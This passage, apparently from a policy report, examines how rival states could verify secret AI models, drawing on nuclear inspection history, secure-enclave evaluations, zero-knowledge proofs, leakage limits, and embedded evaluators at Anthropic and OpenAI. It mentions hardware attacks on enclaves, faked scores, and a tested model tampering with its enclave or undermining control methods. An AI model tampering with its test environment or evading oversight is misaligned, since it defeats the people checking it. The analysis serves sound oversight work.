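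In a supervised session, testers work on the host's computers and leave the transcripts there, so the host can show them full reasoning traces with less risk. Twenty testers reading 250 words a minute for two 40-hour weeks would get through about 24 million words, or roughly 32 million tokens. That is less than 1% of what DeepSeek used, and the testers could take away only their notes and what they remembered. The host could also give them a cryptographic hash of each transcript, which would reveal any later change.

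Testers couldn't analyse the transcripts at home, though, or read everything a large automated test produced. They might have to accept a score from software that both sides had inspected.

None of these arrangements stops a host from also altering the answers secretly. If the model is already on sale, testers can ask the same questions through an ordinary customer's account, which the host has no reason to single out, and compare the results. Small differences would be hard to spot because a model's answers vary anyway, but a large gap in scores would show up after enough questions. A secret model has no ordinary customers, so its testers would need other proof of what was running on the host's computers.

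## Can a sealed test give the rival a result without the secret?

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades trying to work out how to check an object that its owner won't let them see. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, its rival wants to know that the container holds a warhead. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but a full measurement would also reveal the weapon's design. Engineers have tried to build instruments that keep the measurement hidden and show the inspector only a green or red light. AI researchers are now trying a similar approach with secret models, in which the model and the test questions go into protected hardware and only a score comes out.

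### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency designed an inspection system of this kind in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners first looked for a detector that couldn't pick up any secrets, and found none. They settled on an information barrier, a device between a secret measurement and an inspector that passes on only an agreed answer.

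The barrier was to check whether each container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as of plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. A container that passed all three checks held weapons-grade plutonium, but not necessarily a warhead. The governments had considered confirming actual warheads but decided that this would put too many secrets at risk.

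The project ended in 2002, after new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Its final report found no technical problem that would stop inspections. But VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that Shea later named an unresolved technical problem, which was how inspectors could know that the instrument itself was genuine.

### The host and the inspector must both trust the device

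The host has to be sure that an information barrier leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that its results are genuine. Arms control experts call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two checks conflict because the inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement, when it may still contain the host's secrets. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that nobody had satisfied both sides at once after almost thirty years of research.

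In a joint exercise in December 2010, Britain and Norway found that protecting a secret can keep inspectors from trusting a test. Norwegian experts played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site under an invented treaty. Their hosts wouldn't say how the warhead container was built, so the Norwegians couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on it. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and they left without a workable inspection plan.

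Norway and the United Kingdom also worked together to build an information barrier from ordinary electronic parts to check the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. They tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the barrier worked in the laboratory, but that they still had to learn how to interpret a pass or a fail from an unknown object in the field.

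Kütt and Glaser's solution was to build an information barrier around very old electronics, in this case an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, few enough for hobbyists to have mapped every one. Its designers could hardly have planted a hidden switch to defeat an inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The machine could tell slightly different radioactive objects apart in two or three minutes. An AI model needs chips with billions of transistors, so this solution wouldn't work for the main part of an AI test.

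### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags held the same number of marbles, and Bob has learned nothing about what that number was.

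A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a full design for a physical version. The inspector wants to know whether a test warhead matches a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each one into a bank of detectors, which would normally record an image of the inside. The host cancels the image by loading counts into the detectors beforehand.

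Suppose every detector should finish with 5,000 counts. If the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads 3,800 counts there in advance. A matching warhead also adds about 1,200, so the inspector sees the same total at every detector, give or take about 70 from chance. If someone has removed plutonium and 1,500 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300 and the inspector can detect the fraud.

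A dishonest host could load 3,500 into the detectors meant for the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last minute which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so the host has an even chance of guessing wrong each round. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, reviewed the design at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and found two weaknesses that also matter for AI. The method shows only that objects are alike, and they could all be identical empty containers. Someone must therefore vouch for the reference warhead, perhaps because inspectors watched it come off a deployed missile. The method also protects the secret only when the object passes. When the counts don't cancel, the inspector sees part of what the host loaded, which is a negative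 image of the warhead. Even a misaligned detector could reveal something about the warhead.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later laboratory experiment that compared objects through a filter of unknown thickness. The inspector could learn only the combined mass of the object and the filter, so a thick enough filter would hide anything useful about a warhead.

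### How a sealed AI test works

In an AI test, a secure enclave takes the place of the information barrier. This is protected hardware that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test would go:

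1. The host and the tester agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and grade its answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented computer. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but not to look inside.
3. The chip calculates a hash, a short code, for each piece of software in the enclave and signs the list. Each side checks the signature and compares the codes with those of the software it has approved.
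4. The host sends in its model's weights and the tester sends in its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test.
6. The score comes out, and the enclave erases everything else.

Because both sides have checked the program, the host can't secretly alter the answers on their way to the grader. But checking the program can expose secrets, since the host's code may reveal the model's design and the tester's code may reveal how the tester looks for dangerous behaviour. Trask and colleagues let each side black out some lines. Software then confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

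### Trials so far

Three trials show the method's progress. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, organised the first with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, 2024). In the second, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system at Cambridge University (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Google DeepMind took part in the most recent, which Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in August 2026 (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

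| Trial | Model | Questions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model standing in for a secret one | Five rows of a biology dataset | 71 seconds to load and run, in a 28-minute session |
| Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to save memory | 500 from each of three public tests | 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip |
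| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model of undisclosed size | Unpublished requests about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms | Less than 5% slower, according to figures from the chip's maker |

The Cambridge system looks far too slow for serious use, and each token cost about 48 times as much as on the AI chip. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors, which managed only 2.0 tokens a second even without an enclave. Newer AI chips have their own enclaves, and Google's trial used one. People now take up more of the time than the hardware does. In the 2024 trial, they spent nearly 27 of the 28 minutes agreeing what to run.

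Google's trial was the first to protect a real commercial model and a real secret test at the same time. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied one set of questions through the auditing nonprofit AVERI, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions or the responses. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on similar tests.

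The details of the trial would reassure a rival state less. Google supplied the model, owned the computers, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full inspection. AVERI's staff also read the model's answers, which told them much more than a score would, so the trial hid the model's behaviour from AVERI less well than it hid the test from Google.

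The 2024 trial also ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about 60 such chips. These chips would all have to exchange encrypted data, and the trial's researchers warned that even the timing of the exchanges could reveal something about the model.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

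The host can also use cryptography instead of special hardware to prove what a model did. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The tester can check the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

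The difficulty is that these proofs take so much computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that rate, a thousand answers would take more than ten days. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 4.7 trillion parameters would need nearly four days for each answer. This is a rough estimate because many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and both methods and hardware improve. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expected the computation required to limit these proofs to fairly narrow uses unless someone made a breakthrough.

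One way to save time is to accept less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof in which the host sends a message about its calculation, the tester replies with a random challenge, and the host answers it. The method accepts answers that are close to what the committed model would have produced. That may be good enough for measuring ordinary performance, but it is less suitable for rare failures, because a host allowed a 1% discrepancy might use it to hide a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

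Some tests may be impossible to check quickly, such as those in which the model uses outside tools. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses computations that consult an outside source, which the theory treats as a black box that both sides can query. Earlier researchers had found limits on how quickly anyone could check such computations, even with no secrets to protect.

These proofs also protect only the host, which sees the tester's questions because it has to run the model on them. An enclave hides the questions too, which is a large advantage in tests between rivals.

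### Counting the bits

The number of possible results sets a strict upper limit on how much a sealed test can leak. A result that could take any of N forms carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A thousand separate pass-or-fail results can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, so they carry at most 1,000 bits. Reporting only the total score, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000, lowers the limit to just under 10 bits. Reporting only whether the model reached the pass mark lowers it to one bit.

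A million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would contain 10 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token could carry up to 16.6 bits. Most text is fairly predictable, but even at one bit per token the transcripts would carry 10 billion bits, ten million times as much as the thousand results.

These limits hold even if the tester cheats. Suppose its program ignored the questions and copied the model's weights into the list of results. At eight bits per weight, a thousand one-bit results could hold 125 weights out of perhaps trillions. A thousand bits is also too little data to distil a model from, since it is only about as much as a line of plain text.

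The host would still have to block other leaks. A dishonest program that could choose to finish at any of 1,024 different times could send another 10 bits through its timing, so every run should last the same time. Repeated tests can also reveal more than a single test. A host might agree to reveal only whether its model scored above a pass mark, but a tester who repeated the test with different pass marks could find the exact score out of 1,000 in ten runs.

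A useful test can't reduce the leak to nothing either, because a reliable answer is itself information, even if the designers hide everything else. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a minimum leak for checks that separate human writing from machine writing, and the reasoning applies to any pass-or-fail check. If genuine and fake items are equally likely beforehand, a check that passes every genuine item and 5% of fakes must reveal at least 0.83 of a bit.

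Daley uses "filterability" to mean a government's ability to provide evidence of compliance without revealing other secrets. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He doesn't think this research shows that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state, which could combine many small results with what its spies already know.

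### Sometimes one bit is the secret

The number of bits a tester learns doesn't measure how important the information is. A rival could learn from a single bit whether the host's model can break into the rival's power grid. CAISI needed only the scores from 16 sets of tests to estimate how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind American models. If each score were out of 1,000, all 16 would fit into 160 bits.

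A government may also want to keep its rivals uncertain. Marleau and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons. For such a government, even a perfectly sealed test would reveal what it wants to hide, because the rival would still learn the result.

The designers of the Trilateral Initiative chose questions with unsurprising answers. Everyone knew that American and Russian weapons contained weapons-grade plutonium, so a pass revealed almost nothing about them. The closest AI equivalent would be a question about safeguards, such as whether the model refuses to help with nerve gas in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. Most people would expect a major developer's model to pass, but a pass would still reassure a nervous rival while revealing very little about the model's abilities.

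If the model failed, however, the rival would learn that its safeguards were weak and perhaps worth attacking, much as a failed warhead comparison exposes part of the image. The host could run a similar test in private first and withdraw if the model did badly, but the rival would also learn something from a last-minute withdrawal.

Questions about ability are harder to answer without revealing secrets. If the two sides set the pass mark at a level that public models have already reached, the secret model would almost certainly pass, and the rival would learn almost nothing. A result against a mark high enough to be informative would give away the information the host most wants to protect.

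### Who holds the machine, and who designed the chip?

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's central assumption is that the cloud company and the chip maker must not work together against the user. This is reasonable for two companies doing business but much less so for two states, because the host's government may be able to give orders to both the cloud company and the chip maker.

Anyone who physically holds the machine may be able to break its protections without the chip maker's help. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker with such keys can forge an attestation for software that isn't running in an enclave. Google's trial relied on the same Intel technology to protect its main memory.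 A host that held the machine could use an attack like this to read the questions and fake the score, and a tester that held it could steal the weights.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), by an American research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. There are several ways to reduce the risk:

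- Both sides could guard the machine from the moment it leaves its packaging until they destroy it. An attacker has to touch the hardware, and a test lasting a few days gives little opportunity under constant watch.
- The host could bring several identical machines and let the tester choose one at the last minute. The tester would take the others apart to look for tampering. Marleau and colleagues thought this kind of late choice was one of the best parts of the warhead design. American export controls might not allow a Chinese team to take advanced chips home, though, so the dismantling might have to happen on the spot.
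- Engineers could put the machine in a case that disables it when someone tries to open it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that similar cases have protected security chips for over 20 years.

None of these would find a weakness the designer had put in every copy of a chip. The leading AI chips are American, so Chinese testers would have to wonder whether Washington had a copy of the signing key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips and letting each side rely on the result from the chip it trusts. A false score would then have to fool both sides. But the secret could leak if any one of the chips failed to protect it, and an American company would be loading its most valuable model into a Chinese chip.

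Some researchers are looking for methods that don't require both sides to trust the same processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that goes into and out of a group of AI chips. The fingerprints are raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone still has to check that the computation was correct. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) looks for equipment that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centres.

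In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that within a few years states could verify rules about what data centres compute, if they invested heavily in special-purpose checking hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected. With the chips on sale today, rivals can trust a sealed test only as much as they trust the guards around the machine.

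### Is it the right model?

An attestation can show exactly which file the testers examined, but the host might use a different one afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to check that the two match. The enclave publishes the model's hash along with its score. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave checks that it is running a model with the same hash and returns proof of this with the answer, so the customer knows that the model answering is the one that was tested.

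This works only when someone outside can request the proof, and a model that plans cyberattacks for a defence ministry has no outside customers. Inspectors could pick one of the ministry's servers at random, as they might pick a reference warhead from a deployed missile, and have the server's chip sign the hash of whatever it was running. But the ministry would have to let them in, and they still couldn't check a server they didn't know existed.

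The hash also changes when the developer changes a single weight. Companies update their models often, and a rule that allowed some updates without a new test would let the host alter the model after it had passed. The safest rule is probably to retest every new version. This takes fairly little work with a sealed test, because the questions stay secret and the tester can reuse them.

### Can a sealed test search for surprises?

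Red-teamers don't usually know in advance what they are looking for. They try something, read the answer and follow up on whatever looks odd. In the simplest kind of sealed test, the tester must write every question beforehand and never sees an answer, so the test can measure only dangers that someone has already thought of.

The tester could regain some of this flexibility by sending an AI system into the enclave to do the red-teaming. The system would write a prompt, read the reply and decide what to try next, and only the number of successful attacks would leave the enclave. The two sides would agree beforehand on what counted as a success, but they wouldn't need to agree on the prompts. The AI agents in *AuditBench* found some hidden behaviours without human help, so the idea is plausible.

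This would also let a host give the tester more access. Inside an enclave, the automated tester could read the probabilities behind each answer, or train the model on one correct answer to see whether it had been hiding an ability, and still leak no more than the result it reported. A host that would never let a rival's experts fine-tune its best model might let their software do so inside the enclave and report one number.

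The automated tester would also contain secrets, such as methods for getting past safeguards, and the government that supplied it would have to trust the enclave to protect them. That government might also have to send in one of its best models, because a weak model may not be able to break a strong one. If the enclave failed, each side could have a model stolen.

People are still better at noticing when a test has gone wrong. In the Cambridge trial, the model scored 51.4% on a set of general-knowledge questions. Someone who looked at the answers could see that the grading program had failed to read some of them, and excluding those answers raised the score to 57.4%. Nobody would have noticed the error in a fully sealed test. An automated tester might similarly count a harmless answer as a successful attack, and a host accused based on one number could not defend itself.

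The two sides could compromise by releasing a few transcripts. The program could choose 20 at random, and both sides could read them together to see whether the grading made sense. At 1,000 tokens each, the transcripts would total only 20,000 tokens, far too few to train a copy. The host would want to remove any working exploit first, and the tester would then want to know how much the host had removed.

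The model under test could also threaten the enclave. Claude Mythos found flaws in every major operating system, and enclaves run one too. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its surroundings, the hashes would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But they explain that someone who logs in to a badly configured enclave can change its software after the chip has signed the list. A model that gained similar access during the test might do the same. For a test of hacking skills, the two sides should keep the enclave's software as small as possible and cut every outside connection except the one that carries the score.

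## Can a neutral party see the model on the rival's behalf?

A sealed test requires the host and its rival to trust a chip. They could instead choose a third party they both trust to examine the model closely. Its experts would work on the host's premises, perhaps with access to reasoning traces, training records and the developer's staff. The host would read their draft and remove anything secret, and the rival would then receive the conclusions and any remaining evidence.

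If a neutral party tested the model, the rival's own experts would never use it, so they couldn't collect its answers for distillation or leave with a jailbreak. The neutral party could also follow up on anything odd, which is difficult in a sealed test. But secrets could still leak if one of its staff reported to a government, if someone hacked its computers, or if its conclusions revealed what the host wanted to hide. Weapons inspectors have had trouble with all three.

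### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Few people knew how to do this work, and most of them worked for governments. UNSCOM therefore borrowed its inspectors from member states, which kept paying them. It also borrowed equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane.

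From 1996, some inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate, carried hidden radio scanners into Iraq to overhear the security units that were helping to conceal weapons programmes. The inspectors had good reason to want the recordings, but the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone who hoped to overthrow him. In 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping, and American analysts decided how much to pass back to UNSCOM.

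The Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the intelligence link in January 1999. In March the Post reported that American technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. For about three years they had used the antennas to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

UNSCOM never worked in Iraq again. The newspaper reports were only part of the reason. Iraq had stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. But the reports confirmed what Iraq had alleged for years, and UNSCOM's defenders on the Security Council could say little in response. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose staff were paid by the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but refused to give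 information in return. Inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002.

An AI evaluator that borrowed experts or software from one of the two governments would run the same risk. Whoever wrote the program that sends prompts to a model and grades the replies could make it keep a copy of every reply.

### The IAEA's rules and Iran's accusation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has stricter rules. Its statute forbids staff from taking instructions from governments or disclosing industrial secrets they learn at work. Under its standard inspection agreement, it may pass confidential details only to staff who need them and, where necessary, to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 states. A country can reject individual inspectors. It can also have the agency read especially sensitive design information on the country's premises, so that no copy leaves.

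A state's right to reject inspectors can weaken an inspection. In September 2023, Iran used this right to exclude several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. A state with the same right over AI testers could reject those who seemed most likely to find something.

In June 2025 Iran accused the agency of letting confidential information reach Israel. Iranian media said that captured Israeli documents showed the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed in attacks. The agency rejected the charge. Outsiders can't settle the matter, but the Security Council had published the names of several leading Iranian scientists in a 2007 sanctions list, so Israel didn't need a source inside the agency to learn those. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents,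 which would mean that an inspected state had spied on its inspectors.

The agency's ordinary work also revealed information. On 31 May 2025, the agency reported to its board that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and news agencies had the report within hours. Measuring that stock is the agency's job, but the figure also showed Iran's enemies how close the country was to having material for several bombs. Israel attacked on 13 June. The report probably didn't cause the war, since Israel had many reasons to attack and similar figures had appeared every few months. Iran suspended cooperation anyway, and the inspectors left in early July, which shows that an intermediary can lose its access over an unproven accusation.

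### METR's access to Anthropic

In autumn 2026, American AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, the closest AI has come to a neutral inspectorate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, got the widest access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a six-person METR team employee-level access. The team received company computers, desks and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) ("Anthropic gives six people from the outside evaluator METR employee-level internal access"). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

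Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses an intermediary because it can't show the public everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR writes for the public rather than for a rival government, but Chinese developers can read whatever it publishes. Anthropic's redactions are therefore a fair guide to what a host would remove from a report before a rival saw it.

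### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's first large study under these conditions examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so the study was not a red-teaming exercise.

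METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR found some of them hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether this mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

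Readers could still see how METR analysed an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many tests:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
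| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The published analysis is consistent with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR used hidden evidence to settle on a figure near two, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must trust its reading of that evidence "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff weren't unanimous. Another team might have chosen a different number from the same evidence.

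Much of the evidence that would persuade a sceptic was the same information being kept secret. A company can hardly prove how AI speeds up its research without showing how it does that research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the Chinese government received the same report, it would have to take METR's word for most of it. The problem would be smaller in a test of whether a model refuses to help with nerve gas, because a host could release many of the refusals without revealing how it built the model.

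Competitors could learn something useful even from the redacted report. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October, though it was far from sure. A rival government deciding how much to invest in automated AI research would want that estimate.

METR's access revealed information that Anthropic had not published. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.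 A third party can therefore catch a host giving the public a more reassuring version of its figures, while most of the underlying data stays private. This may be the most valuable service an intermediary provides to a rival that expects the host to do so.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works on an agreed subject in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo sent six people for four months to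 find out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's methods for controlling them.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

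By early December Apollo was complaining too. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on its access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

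Anthropic let its evaluators see a great deal and withheld evidence from the public afterwards. OpenAI, by Apollo's account, is restricting what the evaluators see. That protects secrets better, because a dishonest employee or a hacker can't steal information the evaluator never had. But it also makes the verdict less informed. A host that feared the third party itself would probably choose OpenAI's approach.

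Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's agreement allows it to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. A rival that knows the testers saw only one stage of training can discount their findings accordingly. Two states should include the same right in any agreement, since it places almost no burden on the host.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four American companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving what METR could disclose. METR admits its need for good relations affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider very relevant, and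 it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An intermediary between two states would need the goodwill of both, but even if it tried not to invite comparisons, each government would compare its report with the other's to see who was ahead.

### The third party as a target

Hackers have already targeted METR. METR (2026) reports that in March someone stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing that the heavy traffic looked normal. In May it faced a longer campaign by attackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords.

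At about the same time, a bug in one of METR's public websites exposed a database that mistakenly included output from sensitive models. METR took the site down when it learned of the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found it. METR believes nobody took any sensitive data, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

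These attackers were probably criminals. A body that held secrets about both American and Chinese models would attract intelligence services, which have more time and better tools. The body could limit the damage from a breach by storing as little as possible. Its experts could do their analysis on the host's computers and leave the data there, much as the IAEA can read sensitive designs without taking copies.

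People can also give secrets away by accident. METR (2026) explains that, to protect confidential information, its staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn not to confirm even that METR *lacks* access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which ones it has. A neutral body would have to be just as careful about its timetable. If its experts suddenly extended a visit to one country, the other would guess that they had found something.

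### Who could do this between the United States and China?

METR has the skills for this role but is not neutral. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, every listed evaluation done in partnership with a developer involves an American company. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement. It takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing from American developers. Beijing is unlikely to accept METR as a judge, and Washington would object just as strongly to a Chinese institute.

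Singapore is a more plausible candidate. It has good relations with both countries, has hosted unofficial talks between them, and has an AI safety institute that supplied questions for Google's sealed test. But writing questions is much easier than leading an inspection of a secret model. Singapore also depends heavily on trade with both countries, so either could pressure it.

A UN body would suit China better than it would suit the United States. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the United States voted against the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026. The panel summarises research and covers only non-military AI. It has no laboratory and no right to examine anyone's model, so the UN would have to build an inspectorate almost from nothing.

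Skilled people would be the hardest thing for a neutral body to get. METR spent about half a person-year on one question about one company, without testing a model. Red-teaming models in two countries would take specialists in cyberattacks, biology and machine learning. Even skilled teams with access to a model's weights have missed hidden behaviour in auditing games. Many people with these skills work for American or Chinese developers. A neutral body that borrowed them would repeat UNSCOM's mistake, so it would have to employ them itself and bar them from joining a developer for some time after they left, though they would still remember what they had seen.

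A neutral body could build its own data centre with the dozens of advanced chips that one leading model may need. The host would then have to hand over the weights, and a thief could steal both countries' models from one building. If the experts used the host's computers instead, they would need some proof that these were running the real model.

American law is an obstacle for neutral experts too. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would exclude a Singaporean inspector as well as a Chinese one.

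### Would joint teams or a second intermediary help?

Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have run a joint inspectorate since 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, while the IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions. Even so, Brazil has kept its uranium centrifuges partly hidden behind panels. The arrangement is weak evidence for what the United States and China could do, because Argentina and Brazil had largely made peace first. Their presidents were visiting each other's nuclear plants in the late 1980s.

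A jointly staffed AI team would reassure the rival more than a group of strangers would, but it would again give the rival's experts access to the model. The team could reduce this problem by dividing the work. The rival's members would help write the tests and watch the neutral members set them up, but only the neutral members would read the model's answers.

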